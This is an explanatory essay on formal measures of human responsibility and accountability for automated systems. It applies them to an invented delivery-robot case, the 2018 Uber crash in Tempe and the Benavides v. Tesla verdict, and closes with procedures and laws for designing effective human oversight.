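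Reasonableness has a technical weakness in that its value depends on the units the analyst uses for costs. For example, when the dairy operator suspects a false alert and checks, his expected extra cost is about 737 shekels. If costs are measured in shekels, the reasonableness of his choice is practically 0. If they are measured in thousands of shekels, it is e^(−0.737), or 48%. The analyst therefore has to justify the scale as well as the costs. The measure also takes the person's information as given, so it doesn't account for whether the person should have looked for more.

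Both the average and the single-event measures treat the operator's ability as fixed. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, model decisions in which conditions change over time. They find that a machine needs high sensitivity to influence people much, but that even a very good machine is unlikely to sway a person who is also very good. The machine's influence can change when fatigue reduces the person's sensitivity, a result they call a "Responsibility Cliff". A score calculated for a rested operator may therefore be badly wrong for the same operator late in a shift.

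### Reducing someone else's options

In traffic, one party often endangers another by leaving it fewer safe places to go. Ashwin George and co-authors at Delft turned this idea into a measure in 2023, called *feasible action-space reduction*. It compares the safe moves a person had, given what the other party actually did, with those she would have had if that party had made the move that the rules or customs of the situation prescribe. In its simplest form, the score is

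(safe options after the prescribed move − safe options after the actual move) / safe options after the prescribed move.

Suppose a pedestrian behind a delivery robot can stand still or take a step in any of four directions. If the robot stays where it is, as it should, all five options are safe. If it reverses, standing still and stepping towards it both lead to a collision. The pedestrian's safe options fall from five to three, so the robot's score is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. A move that gives the pedestrian more safe options than the prescribed one produces a negative score.

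Unlike ResQu, this measure includes a norm, which brings it closer to how people assign blame, but someone has to choose the norm. If reversing were the prescribed move, the same manoeuvre would score 0. The measure also weights every option equally. A pedestrian who doesn't see the robot will probably stand still, so losing that option matters more to her than losing a step to the left.

In 2025 the same researchers published a version for continuous movement, where the options can't be counted, so the calculation compares the sizes of the sets of safe moves. They also proposed that robots use the score when planning, to choose moves that leave other people enough room. A 2026 version extends the measure to groups, because individual scores can miss what robots do together. If two robots block the same exit, removing either one would leave it blocked, so each robot scores 0 on its own, although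 together they have trapped somebody.

### Shares from causal models

Another tradition bases responsibility on counterfactual questions, such as whether the harm would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Chockler and Halpern's measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss as a rival to their own, gives an agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's action.

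Suppose an abort command needs approval from both the software and the operator, and neither approves it. The operator's approval would have mattered only if the software had also approved, so N, the number of other decisions that would have had to change for hers to matter, is 1. Her responsibility is 1/(N + 1), or 1/2, and so is the software's. If either could have aborted alone, N would be 0 and each would have a responsibility of 1. These numbers are therefore degrees of responsibility and need not add up to 100%.

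Douer and Meyer object that this measure is deterministic and works only for a known set of actions and a known outcome. Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic partly answer this objection in a 2022 paper that uses *decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes*, which model several agents pursuing a common goal over many steps, each seeing only part of the situation. They translate such a model into a causal one, in which equations and chance events determine everything that happens. To test a decision, the analyst changes it but keeps the chance events the same, then works out what would have followed, including how the other agents would have reacted.

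An operator's actions can depend on what the software does. If the software had sounded an alarm, the operator might have stopped the robot, so the software's silence can be a cause of her inaction. Triantafyllou and his co-authors found that some well-known definitions of causation identify counterintuitive causes in such sequences, and they proposed one that takes more account of how agents' actions depend on each other. They also argue that a score should reflect how many of the causes an agent took part in, and that an agent's ability to manipulate its own score needs to be considered.

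The standard tool for dividing a fixed total of blame is the *Shapley value* from game theory. The analyst corrects the agents' mistakes one at a time, notes how much each correction improves the outcome, and averages over every possible order. In a 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and his co-authors showed that this method doesn't always reward an agent for performing better. A related method, the Banzhaf index, can assign too much blame in total. Triantafyllou's group designed an alternative that avoids both problems but leaves part of the loss unexplained. That would be a serious drawback for a court that has to make somebody pay all the damages, but it may be acceptable in a safety review.

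### Accountability for an assigned task

None of these calculations takes into account whose job it was to prevent the harm. Yazdanpanah and colleagues, who define responsibility by unused strategies, added this in a 2021 paper on accountability in teams. They hold a team accountable for a failure if it had been assigned the task and was able to carry it out. They express ability in alternating-time temporal logic and give each member of an accountable team a degree of accountability, using a procedure meant to satisfy fairness conditions.

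The allocation of tasks can determine whether someone is accountable. A passer-by might have been able to stop the robot, but she isn't accountable for failing to, because nobody gave her that task. An operator who had the task but no working stop button isn't accountable either, as Flemisch's rule also implies.

The account depends on fair allocations. As with the drone operator, the task an operator is judged on has to include making the deliveries. Otherwise she would be accountable for not stopping every robot.

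### One accident, several answers

All the measures can be applied to one invented accident. A robot's software reports that the space behind it is clear. Such reports are nearly always right, and the operator always follows them. She has time to check the rear camera but doesn't. She lets the robot reverse, and it hits a pedestrian whose safe options fell from five to three. If the software had reported a person, she would have stopped the robot. Her job is to keep pedestrians safe while getting parcels delivered.

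| Measure | What it measures | Result for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| ResQu | how far her decisions vary independently of the machine's | 0 |
| Share of information | how much of the evidence for this decision was her own | 0 |
| Reasonableness | how good the decision was, given what she knew | 1 |
| Feasible action-space reduction | how far a move reduced the pedestrian's options | none (the robot scores 0.4) |
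| Chockler and Halpern | how close her action was to making the difference | 1 |
| Shapley value | her average share when mistakes are corrected in turn | 1/2 |
| Strategic accountability | whether she failed at an assigned task she could have done | accountable |

These results come from simple hand calculations, and a fuller model might change some of them. ResQu assigns her 0 responsibility because she always follows the machine's advice. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns her 1 because stopping the robot would have saved the pedestrian, and assigns the software 1 because a correct report would also have done so. The Shapley value splits the loss equally between them because correcting either mistake would have prevented it. She is accountable because she could have opened the camera before every reversal and stopped the robot only when somebody was there.

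Reasonableness is the most misleading number in the table. It is 1 because letting the robot reverse was the better of two options on the evidence she had. If the analyst adds a third option, opening the camera first, and treats the effort of a glance as tiny compared with the harm of an injury, her choice may no longer be the best one.

If the camera is removed, ResQu still gives 0 and Chockler and Halpern's measure still gives 1. But the operator no longer has a way to keep pedestrians safe while completing the deliveries, so under the strategic account she is no longer accountable. Most people would expect a judgement of blame to change in this way, which is a reason to prefer the strategic account for judging blame. ResQu is more useful before any accident, when a designer wants to know whether a planned job would give an operator any real influence. Its 0 is an average, so a lawyer who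 quoted it to clear the operator with the camera would be misapplying it to a single decision.

The table also omits the deployer, which could have made the camera open automatically before every reversal. If the operator would then have seen the pedestrian and stopped the robot, correcting any one of the three parties' mistakes would have prevented the accident, and the Shapley value gives each party a third of the responsibility. The operator's share falls from a half to a third, although she did nothing differently.

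## What do formal analyses of the Uber crash in Tempe and later accidents show?

An analyst studying a real accident has to use logs, video and testimony to establish what everyone knew and how quickly they could act, instead of choosing those facts as in an invented example. The public record is unusually detailed for the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system hit her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system and was testing it with one operator behind the wheel.

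### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | looks down towards her phone |
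| 5.6 | radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classes her by turns as "other", a vehicle and a bicycle, never on a path that crosses the car's | |
| 1.5 | classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, judges a collision imminent and suppresses braking for one second | |
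| about 1 | | looks up |
| 0.2 | sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | |
| 0.02 | | starts to steer |
| 0 | hits her at 63 km/h | |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object or as traffic staying in the adjacent lane.

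The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed she hadn't touched it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

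### Would an attentive operator have had time?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still in a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact. By the NTSB's figures, a driver could have stopped before hitting her by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

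These limits look too strict. They seem to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. But a car that brakes to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its initial speed. From 71 km/h, this car needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise have covered in 1.1 seconds. The operator therefore had about 2.8 seconds to respond, counted from the start of the straight, or 4.5 seconds, counted from the first detection. With the illustrative response times used earlier for take-overs, a driver would respond in time in 29% of cases if given 1.9 seconds, 59% if given 2.8 and 88% if given 4.5.

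The real odds may have been better. Uber required operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and trained them with motorised dummy pedestrians. Slowing down without stopping might also have been enough, since Herzberg was walking from left to right and had already passed the middle of the car when it hit her.

But an attentive operator might have seen Herzberg and assumed that the car would avoid her. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and the car gave no signal when it started suppressing its brakes. It was even slowing slightly for a planned right turn. The visibility test also slightly overstates how far away an operator could have seen her. A police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away, but he was driving at 8 km/h and looking for the colleague.

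The NTSB's conclusion seems right if it includes a softer impact, but less certain if it requires a complete stop. The operator is not excused in either case, because she was unaware of Herzberg only because she had chosen to watch her phone, which company policy forbade. When she looked up, she had about a second left.

### What Uber could have done

Other people had chances to prevent the death long before the operator looked down. Until autumn 2017, Uber sent out two people in each car, one to drive and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made recording easier and the change let Uber run more cars. A second person might have saved Herzberg. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator, but those students, unlike the operator, weren't breaking a rule, and a colleague in the car would have made it harder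 for the operator to watch television.

Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retraining nine and dismissing nine. It therefore knew that operators used phones at the wheel, which largely meets the epistemic condition for the company. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

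The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's system on, the car would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But a British research centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

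Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for the switch-off. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash. It could presumably have solved them earlier, or kept the cars off public roads until it had.

The one-second ban on emergency braking probably mattered less than Uber's other choices, although it looks the most damning. Uber introduced it to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and needed about 21 to stop at full braking. But Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s², which it had to build up to gradually. By a rough calculation, braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to between 50 and 55 km/h.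 The car could have stopped before reaching her only if Uber had removed these limits as well as the ban.

The earlier failure to predict her path caused a much longer delay. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking. The car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Uber had revised that software after the crash, so the result shows that the problem was solvable, but not how easily its engineers could have foreseen it. The engineers had some warning, because operators regularly met jaywalkers and Uber trained them to expect this.

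Arizona could have required Uber to submit a safety plan before testing, and the city of Tempe could have removed a brick pattern on the central reservation that looked like a footpath. Both had less specific knowledge of the danger than Uber did.

### Kacianka and Pretschner's models

Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, modelled the crash before the investigation had finished and filled the gaps with assumptions. They applied three definitions of accountability:

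- In a definition from psychology, it is enough that somebody might evaluate what a component of the car did. The chassis and the driving software both qualify, because Uber or the driver has records about them.
- In a definition by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, an agent must answer to someone who can demand an explanation. As the model adapts it, the chassis leads to the driver, who could have braked, and the software leads to Uber.
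- In a definition from management, the accountable party is whoever knew about the component that caused the event and could have corrected it. The model points to Uber.

If the lidar alone could have detected the pedestrian, the driver is no longer accountable under the second definition, because there was nothing she could have done.

The investigation contradicted two of Kacianka and Pretschner's assumptions. The driver had a clear line of sight to Herzberg under streetlights, so the lidar was not the only possible way to detect her. The paper's conclusion about Uber under its management definition relied on early press reports that the car had too few lidar units to detect Herzberg, but the lidar did detect her, 5.2 seconds before impact. That conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the definition. The example lists the chassis among the causes and makes the driver responsible for it,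 so the driver should be accountable too.

Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, written with Pretschner, uses a structural causal model instead. Every variable is true or false, and equations determine the outcome. *U* means that Uber intervenes, *V* that Volvo's emergency brake is enabled, and *D* that the driver tries to change course. *S* and *E* mean that the software and the emergency brake do so. The car takes evasive action (*T*) or hits the pedestrian. The paper compares three designs, writing ∨ for "or":

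| Design | Software | Evasive action |
|---|---|---|
| the driver can take over | *S* = *U* | *T* = *S* ∨ *E* ∨ *D* |
| the machine moderates the driver's input | *S* = *U* ∨ *D* | *T* = *S* ∨ *E* |
| the driver has no influence | *S* = *U* | *T* = *S* ∨ *E* |

In all three designs, *E* equals *V* unless Uber intervenes by switching off the emergency brake. The real car matched the first design because the operator could take control at any moment by steering or braking.

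To find who could be accountable, Kacianka uses the equations to trace which people's or companies' choices lead to the collision. In the first two designs, both Uber's and the driver's choices do, so it is unclear which of them should be held accountable. In the third, only Uber's do, which makes accountability easiest to assign. The paper warns that manufacturers may prefer to keep a person in the loop because the machine can then make mistakes "without clear accountability of the manufacturer". Keeping a person there for that reason would make Elish's moral crumple zone a deliberate design choice. Removing the driver makes blame easier to assign but isn't necessarily safer, because it also removes a chance to save the pedestrian.

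The equations have problems. The first two designs always give the same outcome as each other, because in both the car takes evasive action if Uber, the driver or the emergency brake acts. A machine that moderated the driver's input would sometimes reject it.

A more serious problem is that *U* combines two choices. If *U* is true, Uber has switched off Volvo's brake, but its software also avoids the pedestrian. The model therefore can't represent what happened in Tempe, where Uber switched off the brake and its software didn't avoid the pedestrian. In the model, a crash can occur only if *U* and *V* are both false, which makes it look as if Volvo had left its brake off.

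Separating the two choices solves this. Let *B* mean that Uber leaves Volvo's brake switched on, let *S* be the software's own response, and write ∧ for "and":

*E* = *V* ∧ *B*, and *T* = *S* ∨ *E* ∨ *D*.

In Tempe, *V* was true and *B*, *S* and *D* were false. Changing any one of the three false values prevents the collision, so the disabled brake, the software's failure and the operator's inattention were each a cause, while Volvo did its part. This version is a reconstruction that assumes the brake would have worked and that *D* means the operator acts in time. If *D* included acting too late, the operator's steering 0.02 seconds before impact would make it true, and the model would wrongly predict that Herzberg lived.

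### The guilty plea and the role models

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court. The operator faced a charge of negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Because the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, no court decided whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg, or how much of the responsibility was Uber's. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike negligent homicide, it doesn't require that the defendant caused a death.

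*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) includes the plea in a pair of diagrams. The first shows who had which task before the crash. For example, Uber had to assess risks and monitor its operators, the driving system had to warn of collisions, and the operator had to watch the road and intervene. The second marks how each task went wrong, using a fixed list of words such as "late", "insufficient" and "missing", and replaces some of the assigned roles with causal, moral or legal responsibility.

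The system warned the operator late, and Uber had assessed the risks poorly and monitored her too little, so preventing a crash depended more on her. The structural causal model can't represent this, because it treats the operator's attention as an input that nothing else in the model affects. The role diagrams are better suited to finding the deployer's failures, but they contain no equations, so they can't be used to calculate whether better monitoring would have saved Herzberg.

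In the second diagram, the operator is morally accountable for poor monitoring and criminally liable for endangerment. Uber is morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis. Ryan and colleagues argue that the risk analysis may not have been voluntary, because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns.

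That may excuse the staff, but it is a weak excuse for the company. Porter and colleagues, whose concepts the diagrams use, hold that an institution's moral responsibility ultimately reduces to that of its members. On this view, Uber's responsibility would pass to the managers who applied the pressure. It would disappear only if they too had no real choice, and fear for the organisation's future would hardly leave them without one.

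The accompanying table accurately lists Uber's civil and criminal liability as "not tested", but a reader who compares this with the operator's guilty plea could easily conclude that she was more at fault. The outcomes differ partly because Uber settled and the operator faced charges. The diagrams also leave out Herzberg because she had no assigned task, although the table counts her crossing as a causal factor.

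### Percentages from a jury

A Florida case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, did produce numerical shares of responsibility. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a level 2 system that the driver must supervise, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Tesla blamed him because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had oversold the system's abilities.

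On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensation, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about three-quarters of the total award, although the jury held it responsible for a third of the harm. In February 2026 the judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. An appeal could still change the result.

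Formal measures would have divided the responsibility differently than the jury did. If the crash needed both the driver's inattention and a defect in Tesla's design, the Shapley value would give each half of the responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each a responsibility of 1. The jury judged fault as well as causation, and it didn't have to explain how it reached 33%.

A Tempe jury might have assigned more of the fault to Uber than this jury did to Tesla. Tesla sold a car to a customer, whereas Uber wrote the software, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, chose to have one operator per car and had a camera pointed at the operator. The division of fault between Uber and the operator would also have mattered less to Herzberg's family, because Uber would probably have had to pay its employee's share too. The jurors would not have seen the NTSB report,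 because federal law bars it from evidence in suits for damages.

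## How can the analysis be used to redesign oversight?

After an accident, checking an operator's authority, time, attention and knowledge helps decide whether she was responsible. A deployer can run the same checks before anything goes wrong, while it can still hire more staff, extend a deadline or give her fewer tasks.

### A procedure

For any system that a person supervises, the deployer can work through these steps:

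1. List the harms the system could do. Describe each as a specific event, with a last moment at which somebody could still prevent it.
2. For each harm, name the person who is meant to prevent it.
3. Check her authority. May she stop the machine, does the stop work, and can she use it without losing pay?
4. Check her time. How often will she act before the last moment, counting the machine's own delays?
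5. Check her attention. Could a careful person keep this up for a whole shift, alongside her other tasks?
6. Check her knowledge. Can she tell a dangerous case from a safe one, and does she know which action would help?
7. Where a check fails, either give her what she lacks or move the responsibility to whoever already has it. Then run the checks on that person.

The list is a reconstruction, but its parts have support in the literature. For the first two steps, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* taking a description of the whole system and marking its *decision points*, where an agent can choose what to do, and its *responsibility points*, where agents identify the consequences of their decisions. Step 7 applies Flemisch's rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability.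 Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) add in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that a person left to make moral decisions must not be given an impossible task, such as deciding with too little time or information.

The second half of step 7 is easy to skip. If the deployer makes a shift manager responsible, but he can't change how many robots each operator watches, he is no better placed than the operator was. If nobody passes the checks, the deployer has found a responsibility gap before an accident and shouldn't run the system in that form.

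### Twelve robots and a five-second veto

Suppose an operator supervises twelve delivery robots. A robot that finds its path blocked proposes a detour and takes it unless she objects within five seconds. The harm to prevent is a detour across a tram line or through a building site. Each robot calls about once in 20 minutes, and she needs about a minute to study the map and the camera image. (The case is invented.)

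She passes the authority check because she may reject any detour without penalty, and the knowledge check because she can usually spot a tram line after a minute's study. But she is busy 60% of the time, and about 58% of calls expire before she can start on them, according to the formula for a single-server queue. If one proposed detour in 100 is dangerous, the twelve robots propose about three dangerous ones in an eight-hour shift, and one or two of these go ahead without her looking at them. She fails the control condition for those detours, even if her contract makes her responsible for all twelve robots.

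The deployer has several ways to change this:

| Arrangement | Calls that expire | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| twelve robots, five seconds | 58% | none |
| six robots per operator | 28% | a second operator on every shift |
| a two-minute veto period | 27% | up to two minutes' delay per detour |
| six robots each and two minutes | 7% | both of these |
| two operators sharing all twelve, five seconds | 12% | a second operator on every shift |
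| two operators sharing all twelve, two minutes | 0.8% | a second operator and the delay |

As with the pooled robotaxi assistants, having the two operators share all the robots is clearly better than splitting the robots between them, and the wage bill is the same. But both operators then need to know all the streets, and the deployer has to log which of them took each call.

The deployer can also make the robot wait in place until somebody answers, so that an unanswered call causes a delay instead of a dangerous detour. With one operator and twelve robots, each detour would take 2.5 minutes longer on average, and one or two robots would be standing still at any moment. This is cheaper than a second operator if customers will tolerate late food, but it works only if waiting is safe. A robot that stops on a narrow pavement may force a wheelchair user into the road, and Waymo's waiting cars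 in San Francisco hindered emergency services. The deployer therefore has to treat waiting in a bad place as a new harm and run the checks on it too.

The deployer is still responsible for any calls that expire after the redesign. Even if only 7% expire, roughly one dangerous detour every five shifts would go ahead unseen.

### What the waiting model leaves out

The percentages are based on the countdown stopping when the operator opens a request. If she has to finish her one-minute check within the five seconds, about 97% of calls expire, and even with six robots and a two-minute countdown, about 25% do. Pausing the countdown when she opens a request is probably the easiest improvement, since it needs only a software change.

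The model also assumes that she spends a minute on every call, including those that have already expired. If expired calls disappear from her screen, she is free sooner, and the figures fall from 58%, 28%, 27% and 7% to 36%, 22%, 13% and 5%. The changes rank in the same order, but extending the period now lowers the figure much more than removing six robots does. If calls came in bunches, all the figures would be higher.

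Other omissions matter more for responsibility. The model counts a call as answered once the operator starts on it, so it doesn't cover automation bias, misjudgement or fatigue. It also treats spare time as harmless, although an operator who is busy only 30% of the time may get bored and stop paying attention. A deployer can use the model to reject an arrangement when too many calls expire, since skill can't help with a call that expired before the operator saw it. But a low expiry rate doesn't show that an arrangement works, because the operator may still handle the calls badly.

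### Five patterns of control

The deployer could also reduce the number of calls. Before the shift, a planner could mark on the map the detours that any robot may take without asking. If this halved the calls, 28% of the remaining ones would expire, the same share as with six robots per operator, and the deployer would not need to hire a second operator.

This moves part of the control from the moment of action to an earlier time. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five such arrangements and what each demands of people:

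| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| real-time | one person directs or supervises the machine as it acts | situation awareness |
| distributed real-time | a team does so together | awareness that is complete across the team, even if each member's is partial |
| prior | a person gives precise instructions beforehand | the ability to anticipate the situations the machine will meet |
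| goal-based | a person sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions | the same, plus an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions |
| human-machine teaming | people and machine coordinate as the work goes on | justified trust in the team |

The five-second veto is real-time control, and the planner's map is prior control. Prior control doesn't require quick reactions, but the planner has to anticipate what could happen. In one of the paper's examples, someone sends a drone over a village on a route that avoids sacred buildings, but the drone meets a funeral procession nobody foresaw. Designers can make anticipation easier by limiting how far ahead a person must look. The Harpy, a weapon that searches for a preselected radar signal and attacks its source, can search for only two hours, so whoever launches it only has to predict what will happen in that time.

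Patterns lower in the table are harder to build, test and assign responsibility for. Van Diggelen and colleagues say responsibility is harder to assign because more people share the control and because a person who only set a goal can more easily deny having chosen what followed. They advise using the later patterns only for a compelling reason, such as a fast tempo, a poor radio link or a large number of machines, and staying with the earlier ones where the situation is risky and hard to predict. They judged that machines could not yet work as team members in the way the fifth pattern requires. In their earlier paper, van Diggelen and van den Bosch's group recommended making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. For the robots, that means using the planner's map and keeping the operator for whatever the map doesn't cover.

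The 2025 paper doesn't test the five patterns. The nearest evidence is an exploratory study of three earlier patterns, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021). Health professionals assigned simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, a ward or home, with too few beds for everyone. In one design, the software advised and the person decided. In another, the software made routine decisions and passed the morally difficult ones to the person. In the third, it made every decision under supervision, using priorities the participant had stated in a questionnaire. Participants felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences, but felt less control and less responsibility when consequences came much later. They made little use of the software's explanations during the task, though they later called them useful.

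The study raises a concern about prior control, where consequences nearly always come later. A planner may feel no responsibility for a detour she approved last month, although her decision allowed it. But the study measured participants' impressions, and they all encountered the designs in the same order, so practice may have affected their answers.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. An overseer is effective, they argue, if and only if she has:

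- *causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what would help;
- *self-control*: she can decide on any available action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

The procedure's checks cover the first three conditions. Authority and time fall under causal power, knowledge under epistemic access, and attention mostly under self-control. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer who meets all three is morally responsible, and they summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

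Under the fourth condition, the procedure should also check whether an overseer who can prevent a harm has a motive not to. One example is an HR manager who must hire only the best candidates and also oversee the hiring software for unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look less suitable on paper, her two duties conflict. Holding overseers accountable can help, but an overseer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding.

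Their definition excuses an operator for what she misses while intoxicated, because she lacks self-control. An investigator therefore has to look back to her earlier choice, as with a drunk driver.

Their four conditions apply to one person. The framework "Keeping an Eye on AI" (Gaube and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisation around that person. It separates the *task layer*, where the AI system does its work, from the *oversight layer*, which monitors that work and intervenes. The oversight layer has at least three parts. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over weeks and may lead to redesign or retraining. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In each part, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

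The robots' operator can reject a single detour, but only someone who sees every call can notice that 58% of them expire. Without someone in that systemic role, nobody will discover that the operator's real-time job is impossible.

The framework comes with a form for writing down who monitors what and who may intervene. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The form is useful for finding such gaps, but filling it in doesn't show that the overseers then prevent more harm, which is how Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness.

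The four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues have not been tested directly either. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is consistent with them, but it measured people's feelings, not whether overseers who meet all four conditions reduce risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports co-design workshops whose recommendations agree with the conditions, but this is weaker support.

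### Testing an arrangement with planted faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers a better model for a test. Participants completed six programming tasks with an AI agent, and the researchers had planted obvious defects in two of the results and silent defects in two others. The study distinguishes *perceived* oversight (how carefully people thought they had checked), *behavioural* oversight (what they visibly did to check), and *effective* oversight (whether they found and dealt with the defect).

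A deployer could do the same with its operators by sending them simulated dangerous detours among the real ones. To be 95% confident that operators miss fewer than one danger in 20, the deployer would need to plant about 59 and see no misses. The test may overstate how well operators normally perform, because those who meet a danger every hour are likely to stay more alert than those who meet one a week. But it measures the combined effect of waiting, fatigue, poor displays and automation bias, which no calculation in this field does. Researchers haven't agreed on what else to measure. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, asked a focus group of five experts how to quantify meaningful human control because designers had no metrics for it.

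### Two legal designs

When a check fails, the deployer can, under the procedure, either give the person the means to meet the responsibility or move the responsibility elsewhere. EU law requires the first option and UK law the second, though the two laws cover mostly different machines.

The EU's AI Act takes the first option for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, as appropriate and proportionate. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose suitable overseers and support them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponed duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

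Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the Act, but call the list in Article 14 a loose collection. The list mentions a stop button and automation bias but not whether the overseer understands the system's inputs, and it says almost nothing about her intentions. Courts will have to decide what "effective" means. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, argues that oversight as the Act conceives it may remain an illusion of control. The Act doesn't say what happens to the overseer when a provider or deployer has failed in its duty, so she could still take the blame under other laws.

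The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the second option. It calls the person in the driving seat the *user-in-charge*. While an authorised self-driving feature is driving, she can't be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, answers to the regulator for the driving. The user-in-charge must still stay fit to take over and keeps duties such as insuring the car. She is responsible for the driving again once the time allowed by a request to take over has run out. Her immunity covers only criminal offences, and a 2018 law makes insurers compensate victims. In 2025 the government expected the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

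For a driver the British design seems better, because someone who isn't driving can rarely rebuild her awareness in the seconds available. It stops the law from using her as a moral crumple zone. That protection depends on how long the take-over request lasts, since a short one would make her liable again before she could regain awareness. The design also gives a passenger who sees a child in the road no criminal-law reason to grab the wheel, although she still has a moral one.

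The European design suits decisions such as hiring, where an overseer may have days to read a file and can judge things the software can't. It would work for the robots' operator, who has five seconds, only if the deployer's duty of "support" required the deployer to give her more time.

### Can a deployer use the analysis to shift blame on paper?

A company could use a procedure for moving responsibility to avoid its own. Whether or not it was true, the company could record that the operator had enough authority, time, attention and knowledge, have the operator sign the form, and produce it in court after an accident. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic and overseers can become scapegoats.

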